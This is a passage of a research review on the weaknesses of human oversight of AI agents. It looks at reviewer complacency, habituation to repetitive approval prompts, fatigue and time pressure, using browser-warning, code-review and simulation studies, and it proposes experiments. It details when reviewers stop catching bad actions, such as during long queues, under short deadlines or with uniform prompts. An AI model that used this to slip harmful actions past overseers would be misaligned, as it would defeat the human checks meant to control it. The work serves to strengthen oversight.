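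Many of these checks could not have revealed the problem. In 23 tasks, participants ran a generic check, such as rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to check its own code. In five others, they tested for a plausible problem that wasn't there. Another five times, their test exposed the defect but they did not realise what the result meant. In one task, for instance, a program had to subtract refunds from a customer's bill, but the agent's code ignored them. Testing a cancelled charge would miss this defect, but a charge with an equal refund would expose it because the balance would not be zero.

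The share of defects that participants resolved nearly doubled between the two rounds, although they did extra checks about equally often (92% and 91% of tasks). They improved by choosing better tests and understanding the results. A study that only counted checks would have missed this improvement.

The experiment also tested whether a visible failure makes people more careful. In one task per round, the agent's code failed the automatic tests, and a comment explained why. When the silent defect came in the next task, participants resolved 12 of 24. When a task with correct code came in between, they resolved only 1 of 11. The failure seems to have renewed participants' attention, but only until the next success, so occasional failures may not be enough to keep reviewers alert.

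There are several reasons for caution. The 11 tasks came from only six people, and their silent defect always came last in the round, when they may have been more tired. The difference was barely significant when analysed by participant (p = 0.046). The published counts also differ by one, since the overall rate of 40% after a visible failure implies 14 resolved defects, not 13. If the missing defect belonged to the smaller group, that group would have resolved two of 11, and an exact test on the tasks would give p ≈ 0.14.

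The pattern also doesn't fit well with the idea that a visible failure briefly raises attention. Participants who had not yet seen a visible failure in that round resolved 39% of silent defects, so under that idea performance should rise above 39% after a failure and then return to it. Instead, most of the contrast comes from the six people who fell far below 39%, and fading attention doesn't explain why they would do worse than people who had seen no failure. Showing that a visible failure raises the rate from 39% to 50% would take about 320 tasks in each group.

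### What time, gaze and heart rate reveal

Counts of checks can be misleading, so researchers often look for other signs of attention. Time on task was the most informative sign in Dissanayake and colleagues' data. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Part of this gap is probably the time it takes to repair a defect. A better measure would count only the time until the participant first notices the problem.

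Participants also spent a larger share of the time not typing when they resolved the defect (62%, compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. In real work, a programmer who isn't typing might instead be away from the desk. Neither typing nor its absence is therefore a reliable sign of whether someone is paying attention.

Eye tracking has worked well in simulated cockpits. Merritt and colleagues describe research in which people who missed automation errors had looked less at the part of the screen showing the automated process. Moving that part to the centre did not solve the problem, so people can evidently have information in view without attending to it.

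Gaze was a less useful measure in code review. Across all participants, those who resolved a defect made fewer fixations (pauses of the eye) per minute. But the 16 people who resolved one silent defect and missed the other made more fixations per minute on the task they got right. A cockpit gauge has a fixed place and a single purpose, so a glance at it is probably a check. How fast someone's eyes move around a page of code reveals much less about whether they are checking it. For approval requests, researchers could record whether the reviewer looked at the detail that makes an action bad, such as the name of the folder to be deleted.

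Heart and breathing measures from a smartwatch did not distinguish successes from failures. The heart signal from the participants' smart glasses was too noisy to use. Bodily arousal fell gradually over the session, which may only mean that people had got used to the laboratory.

Participants rated their confidence high whether or not they resolved the defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, at least for comparing the same person across tasks. The 16 people who succeeded on one task and missed the defect on the other rated themselves almost one point more thorough, on a five-point scale, on the task they got right. But people who always gave high ratings were not necessarily more thorough than people who gave low ones.

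Merritt and colleagues tested a new questionnaire about general complacency on 475 people online. People who scored as more complacent on its monitoring questions said they would check automation less often in imaginary situations (a correlation of −0.42), but the study did not observe any real checking.

The timing of a questionnaire matters too. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who accepted more of an AI system's biased advice later rated it as more helpful. They may have trusted it from the start, or they may have rated it highly because they missed its mistakes. Beck and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring attitudes first.

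### Testing for complacency

A study can separate complacency from the other causes by varying the agent's record while holding the workload fixed. Researchers would randomly assign reviewers to an agent with a good record or a poor one for the first 200 requests. Both groups would receive the same number of requests at the same pace. They would also do the same side task, because the 1993 results suggest that complacency may not appear without one. Everyone would then review the same final batch, seeded with bad actions.

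If the group with the reliable agent checks less and catches fewer bad actions in that batch, the agent's record is the likely cause, because fatigue, time pressure and habituation to the prompt should affect both groups about equally. Researchers could record checking directly by hiding the details of each command until the reviewer clicks to see them, though the extra click would make checking take slightly more effort than usual.

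A study can give one group's agent a poor record by making it fail in harmless ways, while showing both groups the same few bad actions. For example, one in five of the agent's approved commands might fail with an error message. Reviewers would then have a reason to doubt the agent without seeing more actions that they should reject. This is better than having the agent propose more bad actions, which would bring back the prevalence effect.

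Error messages also break the monotony, and Mackworth found that even a telephone call could restore performance. The group with the reliable agent should therefore get equally frequent interruptions that are unrelated to its competence, such as a notice that the network connection has dropped.

If reviewers who worked with a reliable agent check less than those who worked with a clumsy one, they may still be checking enough. To test whether they check too little, the researchers could set a penalty for each missed bad action that makes checking every request worthwhile. Just before the final batch, they would tell a random half of each group the penalty and the true share of bad actions. These reviewers would no longer have a good reason to skip checks based on the agent's earlier record. If those who worked with the reliable agent still check less than the break-even calculation justifies,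 and less than those who worked with the clumsy one, their reliance is excessive. If the two groups differ only among reviewers who were not told, those reviewers were probably making a reasonable guess from the agent's record.

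## Habituation to repeated approval requests

An agent's approval requests nearly all appear in the same box, in the same place, with the same buttons, and only the command changes. After hundreds of requests, a reviewer may stop taking in the command, even if they are alert and don't much trust the agent.

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) describes one explanation for habituation. People form a mental model of a warning when they first see it, and they unconsciously compare later warnings with that model. If the two match, people rely on the model and look less closely at the warning. Attention partly returns after a period without the warning, and it also returns if the warning looks different enough from the model.

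A tired reviewer does worse on every request, including one in an unfamiliar format. A habituated reviewer should read the unfamiliar request properly, but a short break may not help them much, because they will still remember the usual prompt. A complacent reviewer checks too little whatever the format, because complacency depends on what the reviewer believes about the agent. Switching to an untested agent would give a complacent reviewer a reason to check more carefully, but a habituated reviewer might still skim the requests if the format stayed the same.

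Habituation also differs from habit, which Vance and colleagues describe as an automatic response to a cue. Habituation weakens attention to the request, while habit produces the click on "allow". A reviewer with a strong habit might read the command but approve it just before noticing the problem.

Approval records alone rarely show why people approve requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle agents' permission requests, notes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Some users switch the requests off and so drop out of any record of how carefully people answer them. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, user review played a part in 105 of 290 reported problems, and 80 of these involved users who had let the agent act without asking. Some faced hundreds of prompts per session.

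### What browser warnings show

Most of the research on habituation to security warnings comes from web browsers, which have interrupted people with them for years. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed about 25 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox users saw during ordinary browsing. Users clicked through 7% of Firefox's malware warnings, but 70% of the warnings that Chrome displayed when it could not verify a website's identity.

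Chrome's identity warnings had three main causes. The organisation that issued the site's certificate might be one the browser did not trust, the certificate might belong to a different web address, or it might have expired. People clicked through the most common kind most often and fastest:

| Problem with the certificate | Share of identity warnings | Clicked through | Time in which about half of click-throughs occurred |
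|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted issuer | 56.0% | 81.8% | 1.7 seconds |
| Wrong address | 25.0% | 62.8% | 2.2 seconds |
| Expired | 17.6% | 57.4% | 2.7 seconds |

Akhawe and Felt took this as a sign of warning fatigue, but they did not measure how often each person had seen a warning before. They also suggested another explanation. A site with an untrusted certificate triggers the warning on every visit, so regular visitors expect it, whereas an expired certificate comes as a surprise. Someone who knows a site is safe may be right to click quickly.

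Repeated warnings can also raise the click-through rate without any change in attention. Akhawe and Felt imagine a user who turns back from one suspicious site but visits another nine times. Firefox remembered such decisions by default, so this user would see two warnings and click through one, a rate of 50%. Chrome repeated the warning at every visit, so the same user would click through nine out of ten. An agent that asks permission for the same harmless command all day can raise a reviewer's approval rate in the same way.

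Weinberger and Felt (2016), in *A Week to Remember*, randomly varied how long Chrome stored a user's decision to ignore a warning, from a single browser session to three months. Over about 1.6 million warnings, the share that people obeyed ranged from 56% to 70%, depending on the policy. Seeing fewer repeats may have made people more attentive. But storing a decision also removes from the count the warnings that the user would have ignored again. Randomising the policy doesn't separate these two effects, so researchers would also need to show every group the same new warning at the end.

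### Tracking people over days

Vance and colleagues measured attention more directly. They scanned the brains and tracked the eyes of 15 people once a day for five days while they rated the severity of warnings. Twenty of the warnings always looked the same. Another 20 appeared in four variations, with a symbol, a red background or one of two animations. Participants saw every warning four times a day, for three seconds each time.

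The researchers also added 20 new ordinary software images each day so they could tell habituation from fatigue. A tired participant's brain should respond less to every image, including the new ones, while a habituated participant's brain should respond less only to the repeated ones.

Responses in visual areas of the brain weakened as warnings were repeated within a day. Participants' eyes also fixated on fewer points, from an average of 9.1 per viewing on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. Within a day, each repetition reduced the number of fixations by about 0.31 when the warning stayed the same and about 0.20 when its appearance changed, so changing the appearance slowed the decline by about a third. Fatigue is unlikely to explain the difference, because the two kinds of warning appeared in random order in the same sessions.

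Overnight, participants regained an average of 0.37 fixations, roughly half of what they had lost over the day's four viewings. Recovery after a long rest therefore does not prove that fatigue caused the decline.

Habituation can also begin almost at once. In an earlier brain-imaging study, *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found a large drop in visual processing at the second exposure to a warning. If approval requests have the same effect, participants could already be partly habituated by the end of the practice session. Researchers who want to measure the whole decline should therefore vary the prompt's appearance during practice, or use a different prompt design from the one in the main task.

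People who pay less attention to a warning may still respond correctly, because they may recognise it at a glance. Vance and colleagues therefore ran a three-week field experiment with 102 students who installed apps on their own phones. Each weekday the students chose three apps to download and rate. Before each download, a notice listed the permissions the app requested. The students had been told to reject any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as deleting their photos, and had passed a quiz on which ones these were.

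Some students, chosen at random, always saw the notice in the same design, although the listed permissions changed from app to app. This closely resembles an approval request, in which a new command appears inside a familiar box. The other students saw a different design each time. Both groups rejected 87% of the risky apps at the start. After three weeks, students with the fixed design rejected 55%, and those with the changing design rejected 76%.

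The students saw fewer than five notices a day on average, so people can stop heeding requests even when they are infrequent. The changing design seems to have prevented about 21 points of a 32-point decline. Because the groups started at the same level, it probably didn't work just by looking more alarming.

The other 11 points could have several causes. Nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app, so they may have concluded that the notices were false alarms. Vance and colleagues reply that this was true of both groups, yet students with the changing design continued to reject most risky apps. This is a good reason to think appearance mattered, but it doesn't explain why that group's rejection rate fell too. The analysis also covers only the risky apps. Without data on how often students rejected safe apps, it is unclear whether the changing design helped them tell risky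 apps from safe ones or made them more willing to reject any app.

### When a new look makes little difference

A field experiment in Chrome had less encouraging results for new designs. In *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning* (2014), Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues randomly assigned browsers to the usual identity warning or one of six alternatives, and recorded about 131,000 warnings over ten days. People clicked through 67.9% of the usual warnings. Adding a picture of a policeman or a traffic light made almost no difference (68.9% and 68.8%), and a picture of a criminal lowered the rate only to 66.5%.

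A prominent new picture would probably have had more effect if people had been ignoring the warning mainly because it looked familiar. A copy of Firefox's warning did reduce the rate to 56.1%, but novelty was probably not the reason, because the rate stayed steady for all ten days and did not change among people who saw the warning repeatedly. Felt and colleagues suspect that the text, layout or default button made the difference.

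Malkin and Egelman (2018), in *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, also question how much habituation matters. They surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users about real warnings and found that people ignored them for many reasons, depending on the context. No single failure, such as habituation, dominated. However, people can habituate without knowing it, so a survey is a poor way to detect habituation.

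These results are compatible with those of Vance and colleagues. The students saw notices every weekday, with a new design each time, while many Chrome users may have seen too few warnings to habituate. Approval requests are closer in frequency to the students' notices than to the Chrome warnings, and usually appear much more often than the notices did.

### A test based on appearance

To find out whether habituation has weakened a reviewer's judgement, researchers can change how the request looks while keeping the agent, the information and the difficulty of the actions the same. After a long run of identical-looking requests, they would randomly give half of the reviewers a new design and then compare how well both halves judge the same seeded bad actions. Other randomly chosen groups could keep the old design but get a new agent whose record they don't know, or return after a night's rest.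 The three causes lead to different predictions:

| Cause of the decline | New look, same agent | Same look, new agent | A night's rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Recovery | Little recovery | Partial recovery |
| Complacency | Little recovery | Recovery | Little recovery |
| Fatigue | Little recovery | Little recovery | Recovery |

One design of the approval request may be easier to read than the other, so researchers should counterbalance them by starting half of the reviewers on design A and half on design B. The new design shouldn't highlight the dangerous part of a command, because then the researchers would be testing the effect of better information rather than of a new appearance.

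Any visible change to an approval request might relieve boredom or make people suspect a test, so another group should get an equally noticeable change elsewhere on the screen, such as a new colour for the window around the prompt. If that change works just as well, the look of the request was probably not the problem. Researchers should also measure the false-alarm rate after the change, in case the new look only makes reviewers warier.

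The benefit of changing how approval requests look may fade after a few requests. Researchers should therefore randomise whether the first bad action comes immediately after the change or later, and analyse early bad actions separately.

A study can test for habit by changing only the position of the buttons on a request. Vance and colleagues cite a 2007 experiment in which people ignored a security warning less often in risky situations when its buttons appeared in random positions. The experimenters attributed this to reduced habituation, but moving the buttons may also have interrupted an automatic click. Adding a group that sees a redesigned request with the buttons in their usual place would help to separate these explanations.

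### Four hundred code reviewers

The most direct claim that people habituate to reviewing agents' work comes from a study of GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of pull requests, which are proposed sets of code changes, that AI agents submitted to public projects between January and July 2025. The 400 reviewers had each reviewed agents' pull requests at least ten times.

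The researchers split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half. The share of approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the median time from opening a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, between the first and last tenths of reviewers' experience. Yu, Jia and colleagues conclude that these changes together fit "reflexive habituation under growing workload" better than a reasonable increase in trust alone.

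The inference depends on five premises:

1. The same people became more willing to approve agents' code as they gained experience.
2. The code did not improve enough to justify this.
3. Fewer comments mean less careful inspection.
4. Longer waits mean that pull requests sat in a queue, not that reviewers studied them for longer.
5. Reviewers did not become more lenient towards all code.

There is good evidence that individual reviewers' records changed. Approval rates rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28% and stayed the same for 20%. But a higher approval rate doesn't necessarily mean that more pull requests passed, because GitHub lets a reviewer comment on the same pull request several times before approving it. A pull request that needs two rounds of comments produces one approval in three reviews, while one that needs a single round produces one in two. If agents' first attempts got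 better, the approval rate could rise even if reviewers eventually approved the same share of pull requests.

Yu, Jia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody measured whether the agents' code improved, and note that all four of the main agents received updates in 2025. The typical pull request stayed about the same size, but size is a poor measure of quality. They also report that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did. But for any one reviewer, experience and the date increase together, and half of the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer. Such short records can hardly separate the effect of growing experience from the effect of improving agents. The rise in approval was clearly different from zero only for GitHub Copilot, so improvements to that product could explain much of it.

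The drop in comments is weaker evidence of less careful review than it appears, because better code gives a careful reviewer less to comment on. Yu, Jia and colleagues argue that reviewers who had merely come to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as closely. However, comments record the problems a reviewer chose to mention, not how closely they looked. The study also found that reviewers whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most, but approvals probably attract fewer comments than other reviews.

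Between the first and last tenths of experience, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4% of reviews. If approvals never came with comments and all other reviews averaged 1.4 comments, that change alone would lower the overall average from 1.01 comments per review to 0.81, almost the entire observed drop. Some approvals surely do have comments, so the true contribution is probably smaller. Researchers could check by comparing early approvals with late approvals, and early requests for changes with late ones.

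The longer wait includes nights, weekends and time spent on other work, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent reading. Yu, Jia and colleagues suggest that backlogs grew, which is plausible, but reviewers could also have spent longer on the review itself. The longer wait isn't what we would expect from reviewers who click "approve" as soon as a request appears.

The comparison with human code is the best evidence against reviewers becoming more lenient in general. In the same projects, approvals of human-written pull requests fell from 37.8% of reviews in January to 29.1% in June, while approvals of agents' code rose. This doesn't establish habituation, because improvements in the agents or complacency about them would produce the same pattern. Programmers may also have started giving agents the easier tasks and keeping the harder ones, which could raise the approval rate for agents' code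 and lower the rate for human code even if reviewers' standards never changed.

The comparison with human pull requests is some evidence against habituation in the strict sense. Human and agent pull requests appear on the same kind of page with the same buttons, so reviewers who had stopped noticing the page should have become less careful with both. They could still have habituated to something specific to agent pull requests, such as the standard wording of their descriptions. But Yu, Jia and colleagues define habituation as less inspection after repeated good experiences, which is closer to what others call complacency or, if the agents' work justified it, rational reliance.

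### What reviewers wrote

In September 2026, two members of the same team and a new co-author examined the wording of 10,104 comments by these reviewers (Yu, Liu and Zhang, *Beyond Lexical Metrics*). Four measures of comment quality stayed roughly flat as reviewers gained experience: vocabulary variety, word unpredictability, technical detail, and whether the comment asked for something specific. Average length hardly changed either, from 17.6 words to 17.5. Yu, Liu and Zhang had expected comments to become more formulaic before approval rates rose.

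Reviewers therefore wrote fewer comments, but their comments were about as long and detailed as before. They may have kept reading carefully and found less to criticise. The comments would look the same if reviewers had examined some pull requests properly and approved others with little scrutiny, because a review without comments has no wording to analyse.

Yu, Liu and Zhang found that individual reviewers' later comments differed from their earlier ones by more than chance would predict, but in no common direction. This is poor evidence of habituation, because people may comment differently when they move to another part of a project. They also trained a model to tell whether a group of five comments came from the later half of a reviewer's record. It scored 0.74 on a standard accuracy measure (F1), but always answering "later" would have scored 0.71.

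The order of events was also the reverse of what they had expected. Changes in the approval rate predicted later changes in technical detail, while the opposite relationship was weak and was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. An employer who watches for deteriorating comments would therefore probably not get an early warning.

The two papers describe the human comparison differently. The June paper reports that approval of human code declined, while the September paper reports no directional change. Either description is evidence against reviewers becoming more lenient in general, but only a real decline would suggest that they became stricter with people or that the human-written code changed.

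### Adding random assignment to the logs

Logs like these can show that the same people approved a larger share of agents' work over time, when this happened, and whether it extended to other work. They can't show that reviewers missed more defects, because nobody recorded which pull requests had them. Yu, Liu and Zhang suggest counting defects found after the code was merged. That would help, but some defects go unnoticed for years, and the agents would still have changed over the same period as the reviewers.

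Chrome's experiments show how to add random assignment to ordinary usage data. A company that hosts code could prepare a fixed set of agent-written pull requests, some sound and some with known defects, and randomly assign each reviewer to see a given one early or late in their reviewing experience. If reviewers catch fewer of these defects later, without a matching fall in false alarms, the decline can't be due to better code, because the pull requests are the same.

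To test for habituation, the company would also randomise whether the later approval requests appear in the usual format or a new one. If the new format restores reviewers' ability to tell defective code from sound code, familiarity with the usual format was probably a cause. If it doesn't, complacency, fatigue and workload become more likely explanations.

With 400 reviewers and one late defect each, 200 people would see each format. That would give the study about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 14 percentage points, such as a catch rate of 70% with the new format and 56% with the old one. The two groups of students in the phone experiment differed by 21 points.

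## Time pressure and workload

Time pressure can impair reviewers immediately, whereas fatigue and habituation build up over a series of requests. A reviewer who has three seconds to read a long command is at the same disadvantage on the first request as on the two-hundredth, and should do better as soon as there is more time. Time pressure is harder to study than this suggests because experiments and workplaces hurry people in several ways, each of which leaves the reviewer with different choices.

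### Four ways to hurry a reviewer

A deadline per decision limits the time for each request, while a session budget limits only the total and lets the reviewer divide it. Suppose a reviewer has 60 requests, ten of them hard. A 30-second deadline limits each hard request to 30 seconds. With a budget of 30 minutes for the whole set, a reviewer who spends 10 seconds on each easy request has 130 seconds left for each hard one.

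*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) cites earlier research in which an overall time budget could do more harm than a strict limit on each item. This may be because people with a budget also have to track their own pace.

A growing queue can put pressure on reviewers without setting a time limit. *Flow-by-Flow* states that careful review is possible only if the number of items, multiplied by the time each one needs, is no more than the reviewer time available. A reviewer who needs 30 seconds per request can handle 120 an hour. If 150 arrive in an hour, either the queue grows by 30 or the average time per request falls to 24 seconds. Because nobody has told the reviewer to speed up, the effect may depend on whether they can see how many requests are waiting.

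When pay rewards speed, reviewers can still read slowly, but they earn less if they do. Researchers can create this pressure by accident. A participant who gets a flat $10 for judging 200 requests doubles their hourly rate by finishing in 20 minutes instead of 40. Fixing the length of the session removes that incentive.

### Why self-chosen speed is misleading

People tend to make more mistakes when they hurry, which psychologists call the speed–accuracy trade-off. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, describes it as nearly universal, from insects to primates. According to *Fast and slow errors*, a common explanation is that people think until they are confident enough to act, and settle for less confidence under pressure.

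Comparing quick decisions with slow ones in ordinary approval logs can miss the harm done by hurrying. *Fast and slow errors* explains that in one simple and prominent mathematical model of decisions, time pressure lowers accuracy, yet quick and slow answers given under the same conditions are equally accurate.

In real logs, slow decisions may look less accurate than fast ones because reviewers spend longer on difficult requests. Suppose reviewers spend 5 seconds on each routine request and get 95% right, and spend 30 seconds on each difficult one and get 60% right. Giving them a full minute for each difficult request might still raise their accuracy on those requests to 75%.

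People also differ in how they balance speed against accuracy, so neither measure alone shows a person's ability, as *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models* points out. For example, a careful novice and a hasty expert could have the same catch rate. People without a time limit usually answer once they feel confident. *Bayesian adaptive model estimation to solve the speed accuracy tradeoff problem* notes that the data then contain no information about how well they would do with less time.

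Researchers have to set the review time themselves. They could randomly assign each request a limit of 5, 10, 20 or 40 seconds and plot reviewers' sensitivity (d′) against the time allowed. The curve would also help in studies of fatigue. If a reviewer gets worse after two hours only because they answer sooner, they should do as well as before when they spend the same time on each request. If they do worse at every time limit, they have lost some ability.

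### Decision aids under pressure

Most experiments on time pressure and automation give people a machine's advice and check whether they follow it more when hurried. Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, had people screen X-rays of luggage for either 4.5 or 9 seconds each. Some worked alone, and others had an aid with high or low reliability. When the advice came before people inspected the image, they performed worse under time pressure with or without the aid. When the advice came afterwards, only those who worked alone performed worse under time pressure.

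An approval request is closer to the first arrangement, since the agent proposes the action before the reviewer starts reading. The second could still be useful where a separate program labels actions as safe or risky, because the screen could hide the label until the reviewer has made an initial decision.

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) gave people logic puzzles in which they chose medicines for sick aliens. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. To create pressure, the researchers displayed the time left in the session and a 60-second timer for each puzzle. The timer turned red when it ran out but did not force an answer.

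Their first experiment alternated five-minute blocks with and without timers for 159 people. The timers had no significant effect on how often people followed flawed recommendations from an AI system that gave its advice first. But people who began without timers worked faster in their next untimed block. They had apparently learned to work fast and kept doing so, so the untimed blocks were no longer a fair comparison.

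The second experiment therefore gave 316 new people a single 20-minute block, with or without timers. Among those who saw the AI system's advice first, the timers cut the average time per puzzle from 76 to 41 seconds. Their accuracy, with half marks for a second-best medicine, barely changed, from 77% to 74%. But they followed 59% of the flawed recommendations with timers, and 41% without.

At those speeds, a person gets through about 88 puzzles an hour instead of 47, with nearly the same accuracy, so an employer could easily take this for a success. The extra reliance barely lowered accuracy because most of the advice was good. If only 1% of an agent's actions were bad, the problem would be even harder to see in overall accuracy. The results don't show whether people lost the ability to spot flawed advice or just became readier to accept any advice, because there is no matching figure for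 how often they rejected good recommendations.

Two recent studies found that people rely on AI more under time pressure, but the consequences remain uncertain. Hua and colleagues showed 129 people 78 pairs of faces, for 2, 5 or 10 seconds each, and asked whether each pair showed the same person. People then saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system, which was right 92.3% of the time, and could change their answer. They changed it for 17.7% of pairs after a 2-second view and 14.8% after a 10-second view. Hurried first answers were less accurate and so disagreed with the system more often, which explains part of this increase.

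When the system was wrong, its verdict reduced people's accuracy relative to their first answers by 44% if they had viewed the faces for 2 seconds and by 31% if they had viewed them for 10 seconds. The difference between the two reductions was not statistically significant, but the system made only two errors at each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The faces also disappeared before people answered, whereas a reviewer can usually reread a command.

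*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, half of them under a 10-second countdown, and repeated the task with AI advice two weeks later. Wrong advice led an expert to abandon a judgement that had been on the correct side of a clinical threshold in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it.

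The paper reports that pressure made these errors more severe, with the experts' estimates off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under the countdown and 19.4 without it. This evidence is weak, because each group had 19 widely scattered errors and a simple test gives p ≈ 0.2. There is better evidence that the experts moved closer to the AI system's estimates under pressure (p = 0.017), which helps when the system is right. Rosbach and colleagues also caution that pathologists are usually short of time because of their caseload, not a countdown.

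Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications*, followed individual US patent examiners through promotions, each of which reduces the time they get for an application by roughly 10% to 15%. They found that with less time, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and that the additional patents were of below-average quality.

This is good evidence that less time makes reviewers more lenient, but not that it makes them worse at telling good applications from bad ones. An examiner who needs more evidence before rejecting an application will start to grant borderline ones. These are likely to be worse than average, even if the examiner ranks applications as well as before.

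### A model of a reviewer's capacity

If heavy workloads make people unreliable, asking them to review more actions could make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* explores this with a simulation. A program scores each action for risk, lets the low-scoring ones through and sends the rest to a person. The person catches every bad action up to a certain number of reviews and then gets steadily worse:

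r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here r is the chance that the reviewer catches a bad action, ℓ is the number of requests they have reviewed so far, and C is their capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every bad action in the first 25 requests. The chance of catching one then falls to one half by the 50th request and to one in five by the 65th, where it stays.

At that capacity, the safest policy in the simulation sends 64% of actions to the person, and 42% of the dangerous actions get through. If the person reviews everything, 57% get through.

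These results follow from the assumptions, as the paper acknowledges, and are not measurements of people. Even the three "reviewers" who agreed only moderately about which actions were risky were personas played by a language model. One person decided which of the 125 actions counted as dangerous and chose 83, probably a far larger share than in ordinary work.

The result also depends on how well the program ranks actions. The most overloaded reviewer in the model still catches one bad action in five, while nobody checks the actions that the program lets through. If the program chose at random, every extra review would add some chance of catching a bad action, so sending everything to the person would be safest. Sending fewer actions is safer only if the program is good enough at picking out harmless ones.

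Another limitation is that the model counts requests but ignores time. Its reviewer is as unreliable after 65 requests in ten minutes as after 65 spread over a day, so the formula can't separate time pressure from fatigue or habituation.

To fit the curve to real people, researchers would randomly assign reviewers to different workloads and plant bad actions at random points in each session. They would then estimate how often a fresh reviewer catches bad actions (always, in the model), when the decline begins, how steep it is, and where it stops. Estimating the catch rate to within about five percentage points at eight loads would take around 2,600 bad actions. Researchers would also need to measure false alarms at each load.

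### When output doubled

Reviewers' workload doubled at one software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The total number of pull requests more than tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so the load per reviewer doubled.

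The share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes fell slightly. If reviewers had become much less reliable, that share should have risen, because more faulty code would have got through and developers would have had to undo more of it.

This isn't strong evidence against the capacity model, because people did not review all the extra code. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an automated tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but silently approved roughly twice as many as before.

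One would expect that pattern if reviewers had a fixed amount of time for detailed review, though a silent approval doesn't prove that nobody read the code. Misplaced trust in AI seems a less likely explanation. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to get a human review and drew about 9% more comments. But the labels were not random, so AI-written changes may have differed in other ways.

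Data from public AI projects also suggest that volume matters. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI had a human review, and that the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with traces. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the data by contributor, so a few prolific people probably account for much of it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate dropped below 30%, but this group was already atypical before agents came into use, when its rate was only about 50%.

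The revert rate is a poor measure of review quality because it also depends on how good the code was before review. Suppose 10% of changes are faulty and reviewers catch 80% of those, so two faulty changes in every hundred get through. If better AI models reduce the share of faulty changes to 5% while overworked reviewers catch only 60% of them, two in every hundred still get through. The revert rate would stay the same even though reviewers miss twice as large a share of the faults.

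Developers also can't undo a fault until they notice it, and they may notice fewer if people read less of the code. They may fix a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. He and colleagues looked for extra bug fixes soon after AI-written changes and found none, but they call this evidence suggestive and say both measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The stable revert rate makes a sudden collapse in quality unlikely. To find out whether overworked reviewers miss more, the company would have to give the same changes, some with known faults, to reviewers with light and heavy loads.

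### Crossing deadline with queue length

Experiments that imitate busy workplaces often combine a deadline with a queue. Bindemann, Fysh and colleagues (2016), in *Matching Faces Against the Clock*, asked people to compare faces while two displays showed whether they were on track to meet a target of 2 to 10 seconds per pair. Time pressure reduced accuracy, though the target at which accuracy began to fall varied from 8 to 2 seconds. Separately, people became more likely to answer "same person" as the session went on, which at a passport desk would mean letting the traveller through.

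In *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, the displays showed each person's average response time and the number of pairs remaining. The researchers modelled them on passport control, where officers have time targets and can see the queue. Combining the two pressures is realistic, but such an experiment can't show which one reduces accuracy.

A study of approval requests can separate them by randomly assigning reviewers to four groups:

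| | About 3 requests waiting | About 40 requests waiting |
|---|---|---|
| **60 seconds per request** | Little pressure | Pressure from the queue alone |
| **10 seconds per request** | Pressure from the deadline alone | Both |

Everyone should judge the same requests, including the same seeded bad actions, so that only the displayed queue length differs between conditions. If reviewers with a 60-second deadline do worse when the screen shows 40 requests waiting, they are hurrying although they don't have to, and a longer deadline probably won't help. Queue length may matter less with a 10-second deadline, because those reviewers can't go much faster.

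The short deadline should be tight enough to rush people, which researchers can check by timing a few reviewers with no deadline. They also need to decide what happens when time runs out. If the system approves the action automatically, the catch rate will drop even when reviewers were about to reject it, so the study should count unanswered requests separately. Pay should be the same in every group and should not depend on speed.

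Each person should stay in one group, because habits from a hurried block can carry over into the next. If each reviewer sees ten bad actions and a reviewer's results on them are modestly correlated (ρ = 0.1), about 135 people would be enough to detect a 10-point effect of the deadline or of the queue on the catch rate. Detecting whether a long queue makes a short deadline 10 points more harmful would take about 540 people.

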